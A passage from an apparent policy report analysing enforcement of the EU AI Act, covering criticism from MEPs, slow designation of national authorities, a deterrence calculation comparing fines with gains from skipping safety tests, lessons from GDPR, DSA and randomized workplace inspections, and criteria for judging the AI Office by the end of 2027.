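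Members of the European Parliament have criticised the Commission. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, said its working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the Act, but the notice wouldn't answer Benifei's complaint if it came after the blog post.

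Two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter from campaign groups and researchers in November. The letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. This is a better criticism than a complaint about speed, because reading unverified declarations faster would not reveal much.

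The Commission has mostly replied to its critics by describing its activity. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and Virkkunen pointed in October to the requests the Office had sent. Neither mentioned verifying what companies tell the Commission. It has the legal power to do this, and could answer its critics by announcing that it had done so.

### National authorities

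National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many started late. Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contacts for eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service. This is only a rough measure of readiness, because a country may have chosen an authority that isn't yet on the list, and some listed countries may have given theirs no money.

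The postponement gives these authorities until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk rules, but they already share responsibility for the bans and the transparency duties with the AI Office. The AI Office mainly handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If an independent company sells a chatbot that pretends to be human, a national authority has to act. In July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still described effective enforcement as dependent on countries designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

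### When breaking the rules pays

A company that thinks only about money will comply if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that an authority detects and punishes the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by not complying.

Suppose proper safety tests would delay a model's release, costing the developer 1 per cent of its annual turnover. If the Commission imposed the full 3 per cent fine, complying would be cheaper when p × 3 is greater than 1, so the developer would have to expect a chance of punishment above one in three. The table shows the same calculation for other gains from skipping the tests and for a smaller fine.

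| Gain from skipping the tests, as a share of turnover | Probability needed if the fine is 3% | Probability needed if the fine is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Above 3.3% | Above 10% |
| 0.5% | Above 17% | Above 50% |
| 1% | Above 33% | Even certain punishment is not enough |
| 3% | Even certain punishment is not enough | Even certain punishment is not enough |

A probability of one-third is quite hard to achieve. If the Office detected half of such breaches and proved half of those it detected, the probability would be only 25 per cent, and skipping the tests would still pay.

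The fine is also based on the preceding year's turnover, which weakens it for companies that grow very fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for example, grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If a developer's turnover grows tenfold in a year, a fine of 3 per cent of last year's turnover is only 0.3 per cent of this year's. Even if the developer were certain to be fined, it would lose less than it would from a delay that costs 1 per cent of this year's turnover. But if the preceding year means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, a slow investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum fine.

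California's penalties are much smaller, at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.1 per cent of one week's revenue. Delaying a new model by a week wouldn't cost a full week's revenue, because older models would still sell. But if releasing it a week early raised that week's revenue by only 1 per cent, the extra $13 million would pay the maximum penalty for 13 violations.

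The formula leaves out costs that may matter more than fines. A developer with a fifth of its sales in Europe would lose about 1.7 per cent of its annual turnover for each month that an order stopped all those sales. A public finding that a company misled the Office could also drive away customers or strengthen a lawsuit, and these effects may be the main way SB 53 deters developers. But the formula also assumes that managers know they are breaking a rule. If they don't, as seems to have been the case with Anthropic's classifiers, they won't weigh the fine in advance, and a larger one would help only if it made the company check its safeguards more often.

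### The record of the data protection law

The GDPR has a higher maximum fine, 4 per cent of turnover, but its enforcement can fall far short of that maximum. In 2013, under the older data protection law, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023. The commission had not proposed a fine, and the board of European data protection authorities instructed it to impose one.

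That was a record fine, but it was only about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue for the previous year. The authority also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers. Before the deadline, a new arrangement between the EU and the United States gave companies a lawful basis for transferring data, so Meta didn't have to stop. Although American authorities had promised new safeguards in return, much of the gap between the rule and Meta's practice closed because governments changed the legal position.

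The case offers some reassurance about general-purpose models. It shows that European authorities are willing to impose very large fines on American companies, and under the AI Act the Commission can do so directly, without waiting for the Irish regulator. Christoph expects this to avoid the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement, where some national authorities have been criticized for lacking resources and making inconsistent decisions.

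For high-risk systems, the GDPR is more of a warning. A national authority will usually oversee a recruitment program, and Marcelin notes that researchers expect the Act's largely decentralised system to lead to uneven enforcement. A provider may face a well-staffed authority in one country and almost no oversight in another. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam also had to go to court themselves.

### Evidence that inspections work

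The best evidence that inspections change practice comes from workplace safety. California's regulator used to choose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't.

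Most inspection data are hard to interpret because inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Such workplaces have worse records than others, and many would have had fewer accidents the following year anyway. Choosing workplaces at random avoids this problem. In the randomised comparison, inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

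This result is encouraging because safety rules are supposed to prevent injuries, and an employer can't reduce injuries just by improving its paperwork, although it might discourage workers from reporting some. The result is also evidence against the idea that enforcement merely moves a company from ignoring a rule to obeying it without improving safety.

AI evaluators have a harder job than safety inspectors because the dangers are less obvious. The AI Office also oversees too few companies to measure its own effect in this way. It could still evaluate some models chosen at random, so that even developers without a public incident would have to expect an evaluation. From December 2027, national authorities could follow the California study more closely by inspecting a random half of the registered recruitment programs and later comparing how often each half wrongly rejects qualified applicants.

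### The case for starting gently

A new regulator has good reasons not to begin with fines. The AI Office is still learning how developers test their models, and companies may tell it more if it doesn't penalize every admission. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic to declare models harmless supports this. A rushed case could also do lasting damage. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and the Court of Justice then held that the testing exemption covered it, every developer could cite the ruling.

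Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that investigations can influence companies before any fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for large platforms in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

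Cooperation needs a limit, since Short and Toffel's evidence supports close surveillance as well as voluntary commitment. The AI Office had cooperated with providers for a year before August 2026, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic then volunteered were not good enough. New York City also started gently, and it learned little about the employers that had published nothing.

A reasonable compromise would be to punish dishonest answers much more readily than honest mistakes. A developer that reported and repaired a broken safeguard could expect a binding commitment and a follow-up check, rather than the fine it could expect if it gave the Office a misleading description of that safeguard. The Commission already has the power to do this, and cases about misleading answers would mostly avoid the dispute over whether the Act covers testing.

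### What would count against ceremony by the end of 2027

Demanding a fine by the end of 2027 would be unfair, because the Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening its case. At that pace, a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2028. At the end of 2027, national authorities will have had the high-risk rules to enforce for less than a month, so a test by that date has to concern general-purpose models.

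The AI Office would need to have evaluated several released models, using the deep access its rules allow and tasks the developers had not seen. At least one model should come from a company that had not been in the news for an incident. The Office should also have compared some providers' written descriptions of their safeguards with internal records and with how the safeguards performed. It could publish the results without revealing anything useful to attackers.

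At least one developer would then need to have made an expensive change because of the findings, such as delaying a model, removing a capability or rebuilding a safeguard. The change should be one the developer had not already planned, which the dates of internal documents could show. Binding commitments would count if they were specific enough to check and the Office had checked them.

The Commission will also have to close its OpenAI and Anthropic cases in a way that outsiders can judge. It could close both without penalties and still refute the prediction if it explained what it examined and why the companies' changes were adequate, or why the law didn't apply to their tests. If by then it has sent 200 more requests, received complete replies to all of them and tested nothing, Meyer and Rowan's account of inspection will fit the AI Office fairly well.
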